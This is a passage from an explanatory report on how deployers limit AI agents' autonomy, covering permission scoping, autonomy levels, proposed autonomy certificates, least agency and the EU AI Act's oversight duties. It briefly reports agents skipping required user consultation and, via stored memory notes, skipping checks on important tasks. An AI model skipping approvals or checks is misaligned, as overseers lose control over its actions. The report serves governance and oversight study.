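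A limit listed in a table has no effect until someone configures the software to enforce it, and not all software makes this possible. Outlook lets an organisation grant permission to send email separately from permission to read and edit it, but some of Gmail's broader permissions combine them. End dates also need enforcing, because an agent keeps its access if nobody removes it on the date. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem by expiring automatically, and FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece about US government agencies, recommends them for agents that take reversible actions.

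The consultancy Gartner instead assigns each agent to one of four levels: observe, advise, act with approval, or act autonomously. IT-Online reports that Gartner matches the controls to the level, from basic access limits and usage logs for an agent that only reads to automatic shutdown for one that acts autonomously. This is simpler to administer, but the phishing agent would be hard to place because it can safely read without approval but needs approval to delete.

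### Autonomy certificates

An outside body could also set the limit. Feng and colleagues propose that a government institute, non-profit or company issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests.

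The "no higher" part is hard to prove. An agent that consults its user in all 300 tests might still skip the consultation about once in 100 runs, by the same calculation as for the phishing agent. Testers would also need to include the situations where it's most likely to skip, such as an impossible task or a user who has asked it to hurry.

The test that Feng and colleagues sketch, described earlier, doesn't settle this because it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to state the most freedom the agent will take.

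A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Feng and colleagues would require renewal whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, with a faster procedure for small updates. Memory makes it hard to tell what counts as a change. Liang and colleagues found that notes from minor chores made agents skip checks on much more important tasks, so an agent could behave differently a week after certification even if its model and tools hadn't changed. A certifier could test the agent with a realistic set of stored notes, but not with every note it might write.

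A certificate also would not guarantee that a person is involved, because a subagent's "user" can be its orchestrator. A buyer who wants human oversight would need a certificate that specifies who gives approval.

### Least agency and legal requirements

OWASP has proposed a more general rule for choosing levels. The unsigned wiki page *Least Agency Principle* says deployers should "only grant agents the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks." The rule extends least privilege, an older security principle that limits what software can access. It also turns OWASP's warning about excessive agency into advice deployers can follow before anything goes wrong.

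The principle is easy to apply to an assistant with a single job, such as summarising mail. For a general assistant, the minimum access it needs changes with each request. Granting everything it might need would defeat the purpose, so the deployer has to grant access for one task at a time and withdraw it afterwards. The user then has more decisions to make, with the same risk of approval fatigue.

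Some limits are legal requirements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer builds some oversight measures into the system, and the deploying organisation carries out others. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

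Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but it does require two people to verify a match made by most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Staging an agent's changes as drafts would probably make compliance easier than committing them immediately, because a person can still discard a draft. An ordinary mail assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an assistant that ranks job applicants generally would.

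These duties don't apply yet. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals with agents more directly. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools, data access and autonomy before deployment, and decide which of its actions a person must approve. It also recommends technical controls, and enough information and training for users to take responsibility for their part.

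### Which limits working agents have

There is little public evidence about how deployers set these limits. *The AI Agent Index*, the catalogue mentioned earlier, found that developers disclose much less about safety than about what their agents can do. The 2026 SANS AI Survey found that 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. But a strict policy may only be an instruction to staff, so these figures don't show how many agents operate under enforced limits.

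Anthropic's records of Claude Code are more direct evidence because they show how often users bypassed its permission checks, though they cover only one product. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will restrict or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered after incidents, but this doesn't measure the limits agents have now.

Purchasing requirements could produce better records. FedScoop proposes that US agencies require an "authority statement" for every AI agent they buy. The statement would list the agent's credentials, network reach, data access, ability to run code and communicate externally, and the actions it can take without approval. Researchers could compare these statements across hundreds of agents. The statements would also need to list what each agent stores between sessions and which other agents it can contact, since either can change what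 the listed permissions allow.
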